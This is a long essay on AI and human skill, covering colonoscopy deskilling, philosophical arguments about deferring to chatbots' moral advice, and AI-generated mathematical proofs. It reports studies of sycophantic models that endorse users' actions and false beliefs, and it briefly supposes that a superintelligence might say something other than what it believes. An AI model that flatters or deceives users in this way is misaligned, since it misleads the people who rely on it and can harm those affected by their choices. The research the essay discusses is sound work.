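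There is little evidence on trainee doctors, and so far it is not alarming. The inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after using AI, though they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study used past records from only six doctors. But two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, warn in the same set of letters as van de Sande and colleagues that trainees may learn to look for the system's marks instead of polyps.

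Losing the ability to check the machine matters most when the assistant is always on, because an outage is obvious but an error may go unnoticed. Levartovsky and Kopylov are especially worried about serrated polyps, a kind that AI does less to help doctors find. Current systems also don't warn a doctor when she has failed to show the camera part of the bowel. If she has stopped searching for herself, she will miss whatever the system doesn't mark, and her screen will look the same as when there is nothing to find.

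Checking becomes less useful as the imagined radiologist's skill declines. When she was right about 80 per cent of scans, she disagreed with the system on 260 in 1,000, and repeating those scans caught 80 of its mistakes. If her accuracy falls to 70 per cent and their errors are still independent, she will disagree with it on 340 scans, and repeating them will catch only 70 mistakes. A manager may soon reasonably ask why she reads the scans at all. Kewenig and colleagues mention a workplace where this sort of decline stayed hidden for a time because the early gains from AI masked the experts' worsening judgement.

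People can sometimes check a machine's work without being able to do all of it themselves. A shopkeeper who can no longer add a column of figures may still notice an absurd total, and an editor can spot a bad chapter without being able to write a good one. Often people need to keep only a rougher skill that takes less effort to maintain, but it has to be good enough for them to catch the mistakes the machine actually makes.

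### Skills worth letting go

The best argument for letting a skill decline is that maintaining it takes time and attention that could go elsewhere. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, which Van de Sande and colleagues call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for adenomas could spend more effort on getting the whole bowel in view, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do about them. She would score worse on a test of unaided detection but might still be a better doctor.

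Insisting that she keep up the old skill could even harm patients, because she would have to do some examinations with the system off to stay in practice. If the system helps her, a few of those patients will go home with adenomas it would have found. They might fairly object to being put at risk so that their doctor could practise. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, puts this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

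The argument is strong where only the result counts. It would be wrong to keep an inferior method out of respect for the people who took years to master it. But nobody has yet shown that doctors use the freed attention as van de Sande and colleagues hope. Gehlen made a similar assumption about machines in general. In the Polish study, doctors found advanced adenomas no more often after AI arrived than before. The argument also covers only skills that are valuable for their results. It doesn't apply to a student who wants to understand mathematics, and it applies poorly to moral judgement, where people may owe it to one another to think for themselves.

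Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the system is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off. Instead of practicing on patients, doctors could work through recorded colonoscopies whose findings are already known, including some in which the system missed a polyp, and learn within minutes whether they would have caught it.

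## Moral advice from AI

A hospital can test a doctor on recorded colonoscopies because it already knows where the polyps are. Nobody has a similar set of correct answers for testing a chatbot's advice to a daughter deciding whether to move her frail mother into a care home. The mother has fallen twice this winter but wants to stay in her own house, while the daughter has a job and two children and is barely sleeping. The chatbot advises her to move her mother into care. Many people would feel uneasy if she did so only because she somehow knew that its advice on such matters was usually right, though they wouldn't mind her taking an umbrella just because rain was forecast.

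In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He happily depends on his phone to get around New York, but thinks there is something wrong with depending on it for moral beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of moral deference. It arises even for people who think there are moral truths and some advisers know more of them than others.

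### What the daughter hands over

Much of what the daughter wants to know is factual rather than moral, such as how likely another fall is and how people in her mother's condition fare in care homes. Howell sees little wrong with relying on someone else for such facts, even when a moral decision depends on them.

She may also know what she values but not how to weigh those values against each other. Howell gives the example of someone whose parents ask whether they were good parents, and who asks a priest whether to lie to them. This person believes in honesty and in honouring her parents, and the priest, acting as "a sort of moral calculator", works out which should prevail. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if the person doesn't know which of her values the priest used. He is most troubled when someone adopts a new value just because an adviser holds it. The daughter would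 be doing this if she came to believe that grown children owe their parents nothing because a chatbot said so.

When a daughter asks whether to move her mother out of her house, a chatbot might reply, "Move her, because another fall is likely and her safety matters more than her attachment to the house." This reply combines an estimate of risk with a ranking of values. The daughter can check the estimate with her mother's doctor, but she may not notice that she never agreed to the ranking.

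### Being able to say why

Her mother will probably ask why she has to leave her home. A daughter who has only the chatbot's verdict can't tell her.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that people should aim for moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. She describes it as a set of abilities. If the daughter understands why her mother should move, she can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reasons, and the reasons from the conclusion. She can also do both in a similar case, such as that of an uncle who falls as often but has a wife at home. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to ride a bicycle, so they don't usually gain them by being told the answer.

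Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told her it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but she didn't choose the act for the reasons that make it right. By this standard, if a daughter merely obeys the chatbot, her act lacks moral worth even if it is exactly what her mother needs.

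The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because his doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, and acts on that reason. A person who follows reliable moral advice seems to be in the same position. Hills replies that the doctor has an expertise the patient lacks, and that in the moral case the virtue belongs to the adviser. That reply works less well when the adviser is a chatbot. Few people would call a chatbot virtuous, and the papal encyclical of 2026 denies that AI has a conscience, so on Hills's account a decision based on its advice might have no moral worth at all. That seems harsh, because a daughter who loves her mother, distrusts her own tired judgement and looks for the best advice she can find deserves some credit, even if she would deserve more for seeing the reasons herself.

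Howell finds the fault more in the person's character than in the act. He thinks a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who accepts on another's word that she should help the needy may feel no desire to help them, and the belief may be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills answers that beliefs people reach by intuition can be just as isolated, and that the feelings may come later.

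Neither argument rules out taking advice. Hills accepts that some people judge so badly that they would do better to find someone to tell them what to do. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than being told, it doesn't follow that being told is bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. This applies especially to advice from a chatbot, which can explain its answer, unlike Howell's imaginary app. The daughter can keep asking until she can explain the decision to her mother. Hills's objection is therefore strongest against a user who takes the answer without asking for the reasons.

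### What she owes her mother

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more suspect than relying on them for other beliefs. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They don't trust themselves to judge, because they would benefit from thinking it fair, so they ask a friend. People may also ask a friend because the friend is better at noticing unfairness, a skill that Sliwa compares to reading X-rays because it improves with practice.

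The daughter has similar reasons to ask. A care home would let her sleep, so she can't rule out that her concern for her mother's safety is partly concern for herself. Thinking harder may not help, because she may use the time to talk herself into whatever suits her. Sliwa thinks good advice is often useful because it ends the deliberation.

Sliwa argues that when moral deference looks bad, the problem lies in something other than the deference itself. In one case, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. It is disturbing that he doesn't know the answer, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. In another case, a woman stops believing it is fine to eat meat because a friend says it is wrong. Here Sliwa blames the controversy, since an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. She would say the same of a buyer who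 trusted one expert about a painting whose authenticity other experts disputed.

That second explanation limits how much Sliwa's defence helps the daughter. Sensible people disagree about when to override an old person's wish to stay at home, so by Sliwa's argument one adviser's verdict shouldn't settle the matter. The chatbot would be more useful for easier parts of the decision, such as whether it would be wrong to move her mother without telling her.

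The philosopher David Enoch offers a more demanding defence in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose the daughter would wrong her mother in three out of ten such decisions by relying on her own judgement, and in two out of ten by following the adviser. Deciding for herself would let her exercise her own understanding, but it would expose her mother to an extra one-in-ten risk of being wronged. She therefore seems to owe it to her mother to defer.

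Enoch also explains why deferring still feels wrong. Moral judgements usually come with emotions about particular things. A loving daughter responds to her mother's bruises and fear of living among strangers, as well as to the abstract fact that one choice is right. Someone who defers may respond only to that fact. If Enoch is right, the daughter can have a duty to defer even though her judgement may then lack these emotions.

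Enoch's argument would apply to an AI adviser as much as to a human one, provided that following its advice lowers the risk. Sliwa's argument about bias applies less well. The chatbot gains nothing from the daughter's sleep, but it has heard only her side. If it also tends to agree with its users, it will repeat her bias to her as advice. A friend who knows the family might have told her that her mother was managing better than she had made it sound.

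Even if an AI adviser never made a mistake, that wouldn't settle who should decide. A mother who understands the danger of living alone has a strong claim to choose where she lives, and a chatbot's record of good advice doesn't weaken that claim. Similarly, it is up to a shopkeeper whether to let a poor customer pay less, however accurate her calculator is.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a machine far more intelligent than any human. His principle of epistemic deference, as the EA Forum summarises it, is that humanity should defer to such a machine whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. If that includes its moral beliefs, Enoch's argument would seem to require nearly everyone to defer to the machine on nearly every serious moral question.

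Before relying on an AI's moral advice, people would need to know that its moral beliefs were reliable. They can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window the next day. To check a moral adviser's past verdicts, they must already know which were right, and anyone who knows that may not need the adviser. Howell doubts that this problem is unique to morality. A person can test an adviser on questions she can judge and then trust it on harder ones. People also trust physicists whose work they can't check, because other people vouch for them.

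Both replies are weaker when the adviser is a machine that people have trained. A machine that could identify what is right would give the same answers as one that could only predict what people approve of, wherever people's approval was correct. People couldn't tell the two apart by testing them on easy questions, and the machines would disagree on the hard questions where people most wanted help. Physicists vouch for their colleagues partly because those colleagues' predictions come true, but moral verdicts don't yield predictions of that kind.

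An early program called MedEthEx shows how a system can learn what its trainer approves of rather than what is right. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right. The program worked out a rule that fitted all her answers and used it to predict what she would say about new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one answer for each case. At best, then, it would be as reliable as its trainer, and it couldn't be used to check whether she was right.

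Bostrom's principle also concerns what a superintelligence believes, but people would have only what it told them, and it might know what was right and say something else. Much of Bostrom's book is about how hard it would be to ensure that such a machine shared human goals, so he was aware of this danger.

A deeper difficulty is that there may be no moral facts for AI advice to get right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath presents the unease about moral deference as a puzzle for people who believe in such facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the puzzle with two cases. It seems sensible for a man to accept a geography expert's word that Tartu is in Estonia, but odd for a man to accept on a moral expert's word alone that eating meat is permissible. If moral facts were like geographical ones, this difference would be hard to explain.

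Hills thinks scepticism is a poor explanation of why moral deference seems odd. Someone who believed that there were no moral truths, and that no moral opinion was better than another, should stop making moral judgements, but people who refuse to defer usually think it's important to make up their own minds. Sliwa adds that the simplest theories without moral facts, which treat moral judgements as expressions of emotion, can't account for moral disagreement. These replies show that the oddness of deference is weak evidence against moral facts, but they don't show that there are any. If there are none, a superintelligence could still tell the daughter what would probably happen to her mother and whether her own values conflicted, but not which values were correct.

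*AI as IA* (2025) raises the possibility that people will consult several superintelligent advisers, on money, health, success or morality, and perhaps ask the moral adviser to help balance their advice. The moral adviser would then have the most influence, even though it is the hardest to check.

### What high ratings show

Researchers have mostly tested current chatbots' moral advice by asking readers what they think of it. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Scientific American reports that 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The raters had no special knowledge of ethics. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*,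 also point out that some of the columns were published before the model's training cut-off, so they may have been in its training data.

Meincke and colleagues avoided both problems. They tested GPT-4 on twenty of the column's dilemmas that appeared after the model's release, and gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that a difference in style wouldn't sway the raters. The raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model's advice scored about 0.1 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When raters had to choose between the two, they picked the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

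In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people dilemmas from the same set in one of three ways.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human expert |
|---|---:|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice from an AI makes people much less averse to it. Part of the drop in aversion may come from a change in the question, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which text was more useful. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people lost faith in a forecasting model after seeing it make forecasts, some of which turned out wrong. That looks like the reverse of Meincke's result, but the people who read the advice on these dilemmas could not see how it turned out.

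These ratings don't prove that the advice was correct, because raters had no right answers to compare it with and Appiah's view is one expert's opinion. People may also rate advice higher because it is well written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

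Ratings can also be unfairly low. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) report that people were less likely to agree with a moral judgement if they believed it came from an AI, whether or not it did. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's justifications than with human ones, but tended to think that humans had written the ones they accepted. The models were from the old GPT-3.5 family, so the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of current AI advice, but it does show that agreement can depend on who readers think wrote the advice.

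### How advice changes with the question

People who are wary of AI advice may still follow it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested this with 18 moral dilemmas. An AI's recommendation influenced people's judgements about as much as social pressure from other humans if it came with reasons, and less if it didn't. This suggests that participants were weighing the AI's arguments, not simply obeying it. Howell wouldn't call that deference, and Hills would presumably welcome it, but people can be convinced by bad arguments.

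AI's influence on moral choices may not last. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found that robot advisers shifted people's moral choices as effectively as human advisers, but that people often moved back towards their original preferences when they received different advice. Temporary influence can still do harm if someone acts on the advice quickly, for example if a daughter sells her mother's house the same week.

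It therefore matters more whether a chatbot gives the same advice when the facts are the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments that found two biases in several language models. The models favoured doing nothing over acting even more than people do, and their answers changed with the wording of a yes-or-no question, while people's did not. A model that leans towards "no" might tell the daughter not to move her mother and then, if she reworded the question, not to keep her mother at home. Maier, one of the researchers, warns that such advice isn't necessarily sound just because people rate it highly.

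Advice can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas shifted between versions towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Two dilemmas are a narrow test, but a daughter who asks for advice about her mother could get a different answer after an update, even if nothing about her mother had changed.

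Chatbots don't reliably predict what most people would say, either. Grizzard and colleagues compared two models' predictions with 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The predictions rose and fell with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. This is a reason not to treat a chatbot's view as a summary of public opinion, though it doesn't prove that the models were morally wrong, since the majority can be wrong.

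For the daughter, the most serious problem is excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* traces sycophancy to training that rewards models for answers people like, which can teach them to go along with users' false beliefs. Alnasser and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they back down. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) looked at personal conflicts and found that the 11 models tested approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

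This is the clearest reason not to treat ratings as evidence of moral reliability, because the advice people preferred made them behave worse towards someone else. It also weakens the case for deferring to such a system on Enoch's grounds. If the daughter's account shows that she hopes to be told to move her mother, an agreeable chatbot may tell her to, and her mother will be no safer from her bias. The daughter would learn more by describing the same facts from her mother's side and seeing whether the advice changed.

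### Losing practice at moral judgement

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor compares moral character to a craft. People become good at judging what a situation requires by facing many situations, making choices and living with the results. If machines take over those choices, people may lose the skill or never develop it, even if the machines give good advice. Skilled workers lost their skills in this way when automation took over their trades. Care is one of Vallor's examples. Looking after a dependent parent is often exhausting, but it teaches many people to be patient and to notice what someone else needs.

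The evidence from colonoscopy and school exercises shows that people can do worse on their own after relying on AI, but it doesn't show that moral judgement declines in the same way. Moral skill is harder to measure than a detection rate, and people practise it often without chatbots. The daughter who asks about the care home still has to comfort her mother, deal with her brother and decide how often to visit. Vallor's worry applies better to someone who takes every awkward message and family quarrel to a chatbot, especially a teenager who has never handled such things alone.

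Advice can also teach. Sliwa points out that a trainee who asks her supervisor about difficult X-rays gets better at reading them, and someone who trusts a friend's judgement about which remarks are sexist may learn to recognise such remarks herself. Whether chatbot users learn this way probably depends on how they use the chatbot, as it did for people practising fractions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI makes it easier for people to act as if they had some special intelligence than to acquire it.

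Some philosophers have therefore proposed advisers that leave more of the thinking to the user. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2018) describes a system that would ask a person about her moral values, gather the relevant facts and tell her which options fit those values best. It would also point out when her choices conflicted with principles she had said she held. The system resembles Howell's priest with his moral calculations, except that she would choose the values it used. It would still recommend an answer, though, and she could follow it without understanding the reasons for it.

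Lara and Deckers (2020) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Their assistant would ask the daughter for her reasons, press her on vague terms and gaps in her argument, and correct factual mistakes, but leave the conclusion to her. It might ask what she means by "safe", or whether she would accept the same argument from her own children in thirty years. Explaining and testing her reasons exercises the abilities Hills describes, so it should improve her understanding more than a verdict would, but it may not lead her to treat her mother better.

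Questions can steer people too. Asking "How would you feel if she fell again?" steers the user towards the care home, unlike "What would she miss most about her house?", which favours the opposite choice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that how willing people are to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends on how intelligent it seems, which they may judge from something as irrelevant as its voice. Users may be less guarded against a leading question than an open recommendation because they think they reached the answer themselves.

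An assistant that only asks questions also depends on honest answers, and the daughter's exhaustion may distort hers. Sliwa's couple asked a friend because they didn't trust their own reasoning, so more of it wouldn't have helped. The daughter could ask the chatbot to make the best case for keeping her mother at home, then show the reply to someone who would gain nothing from the move and ask what it left out. Her mother might also be able to tell her what is missing.

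## Research mathematicians and the meaning of work

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, even if no person understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of this kind, which he had found with the company's model Claude. It settled the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some mathematicians had hoped to spend decades on such problems, and many now ask what their work is for.

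### From test questions to open problems

In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems with known answers. The best AI system at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch considered the test exhausted. The corrections make the scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't account for a rise of that size.

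Open problems are a better test, because they have no known answer to copy. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had only found solutions other people had already published.

Seven months later OpenAI had a real result. An unreleased model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He had conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal the same year, was impressed and said he had once tried and failed to disprove it himself. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics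 and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of those results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It said that a model had worked for 88 hours and shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite values. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. So on most of the problems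 the model either failed or found nothing that OpenAI judged worth publishing.

Outsiders have checked much less than OpenAI has released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. A panel of mathematicians advised the company on the release but did not endorse the findings. The three withdrawals and 14 revisions came soon after the release, and specialists may need months to read a single major proof, so it is too early to call 17 in 722 a good record.

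### A proof nobody has read

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts, and all of Alpöge's proof, are written in the programming language Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is just checking another's work. Claude works by statistics and can produce a plausible mistake, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed rules. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

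A successful check still has to be a check of the right thing. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

- Does the statement in Lean mean what the ordinary statement means?
- Does the code compile?
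- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Alpöge's proof, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, passed within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all the files, found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and confirmed that two separate kernels accepted the result. The communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November. OpenAI's October results are in a weaker position because, as Buzzard noted, nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of them.

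The Navier–Stokes result shows why the written argument needs checking separately. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. If the researchers are right, the Lean proof can be sound while the text that people read is wrong. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and in November they released a stronger result with its own Lean version.

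Alpöge avoided a mismatch by not publishing a written proof. In his announcement, he says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Mathematicians who accept the Riemann hypothesis because the proof checks in Lean are therefore deferring to a machine. They have better reasons to do so than a patient has for trusting a chatbot, because they know what Lean's kernel does and can run it themselves.

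In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people have "digested" them. The first, on a simpler set of fluid equations, has a readable proof. The second is the Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose strategy is clear but whose text still needs rewriting. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes last because it exists only in Lean.

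### Grief, excitement and a warning at Berkeley

Even people who expected AI to do well in mathematics underestimated how fast it would progress. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. In August, Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. For proving theorems, that judgement was out of date about three months later.

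Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, who doesn't expect to ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". It also describes a September talk at Berkeley where the mathematician Ken Ono told some 150 students and staff that the profession they were entering might not exist. They were angry and kept interrupting him with questions. Ono had left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, an AI start-up, so he has an interest in people believing his forecast. But he had also doubted the value of his old work, and told Physics Today (2026) that he had asked himself whether writing 20 more papers that only specialists would read was the best service he could do to science.

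Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a chance of ending up with no high-quality research and no human expertise in mathematics at all. Aaronson could stop being needed while mathematics flourishes, but if Litt is right, people may lose the knowledge itself. That could happen if students stop spending ten years learning a subject in which they expect to be useless. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* notes that AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors would once have given to doctoral students.

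The optimists mostly think that mathematicians will find other things to do. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) argues that attention to theorem proving obscures a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics. Jordan Ellenberg gave the classic version of the optimists' view in 2014, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recalls. He wrote that once a laptop can do something, people call it computation instead of mathematics, and mathematicians move on. They have done this with arithmetic and much of algebra. They can keep doing it only while there is something left to move on to, which is much less certain now that a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

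Some people have mixed feelings. The blog post *Math after AI* describes the pleasure of exploring something with only a blank sheet of paper and one's own mind, and its author feels both excitement and grief. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that he was relieved when Claude solved a problem that had stumped him, but also disconcerted that it took under half an hour. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

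### Thurston on understanding

The American geometer William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* gives mathematicians a way to answer Aaronson. Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treats proving theorems as only one part of that. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, had made many of his colleagues uneasy. Thurston thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few of them doubted it. The newspaper article *Is AI going to kill math?* repeats his example of people who get a computer to print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise that a list of answers isn't what they wanted.

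Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because they thought he was using up its open problems. Thurston thought there was still plenty to prove, but that his papers had given people theorems without the way of thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into sharing that way of thinking, and others joined him.

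AI could have the same effect on many fields at once, and it may be harder to learn from than Thurston, whose colleagues could ask him how he thought about foliations. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" it (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

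If the goal is understanding, work on the Riemann proof is unfinished and could occupy people for years, but AI is helping with that too. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the proof's 17 million lines as 76,000, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with Claude and two other AI systems within two days. Much remains to be done, since the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims and proves none of them outright. Still, now that proving theorems is no longer a human speciality, it would be rash to bet that explaining them will remain one.

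Suppose a model can take any willing student through the proof, answer every question and find the picture that makes the idea obvious to her. Thurston's aim would be met better than ever, without any human mathematician taking part. His argument still guarantees people a place as learners of mathematics, because nobody can understand a theorem on another person's behalf, but it doesn't guarantee that they will discover any of it or that a university will pay them to try.

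Defenders of the profession say people will still have to judge which results matter. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* predicts that this judgement will become the scarce resource as proofs become easier to produce. That may be true for now. Chess players also thought human judgement would keep its value beside an engine, but it did so for only some years.

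No kernel can certify an explanation the way it can certify a Lean proof. The school students who practised with unrestricted ChatGPT didn't notice that it had left them worse off, and a mathematician may be just as content with an explanation that only feels illuminating. One test is whether she can use the idea on a problem the explanation didn't cover. That requires people who are still trying to do mathematics, though they needn't be the best at it.

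*Is AI going to kill math?* gives a political reason for keeping human experts. If a machine announced that someone had tampered with an election, citizens would want to see the evidence and would need other people who could understand it and explain it to them. This seems the best argument for continuing to pay human experts, because it would hold even if the machine explained things perfectly. A citizen who distrusts the machine's conclusion has the same reason to distrust its explanation. But the argument only supports keeping enough capable people to check machines' claims, and they wouldn't need to prove anything new.

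### Who achieved the proof?

Even a mathematician who keeps her job may lose achievement, which the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) is one of the things that make work meaningful. In their account, how much someone has achieved depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person's own abilities brought it about, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person took it on voluntarily. An achievement gap is a good result for which nobody deserves much credit. It is the reverse of the "responsibility gaps" that philosophers already worried about, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems fully to blame.

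Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, writes that he had planned since his student days to attack the Riemann hypothesis and had learned the tools he thought he would need. By his account, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He says he has little mastery of the branch of mathematics used in the later stages.

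The result is as valuable as any in mathematics, and he chose the problem freely and worked through whole nights on it. Only the condition about his own abilities is in doubt, and he partly meets it. Few people could have steered Claude in the right direction, so he has achieved something, but less than if he had found the whole proof himself. The Clay Institute has to turn this sort of judgement into a yes or a no, and has not decided whether to award him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

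The gap is wider in OpenAI's October release, where whoever entered one of the 4,000 problems did very little towards its solution. The engineers who built the model achieved something remarkable, but they could build a machine that proves theorems without understanding free group factors. If the proofs were credited to them, a few hundred engineers would hold the credit that thousands of mathematicians might have earned one theorem at a time.

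### Labour, work and action

Danaher and Nyholm's argument matters less for people whose jobs never offered much achievement. In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt divides human activity into labour, work and action, which helps to distinguish these jobs from ones that do offer achievement.

By labour she means what people must do to stay alive. It leaves nothing lasting behind: a cook makes dinner, the family eats it, and tomorrow he has to make another. Work produces durable things, such as a table or a cathedral, that give people a shared world to live in. Action is what people do and say among others when they begin something whose outcome none of them controls, such as founding a party or forgiving an enemy. It needs other people, and it reveals who the person acting is.

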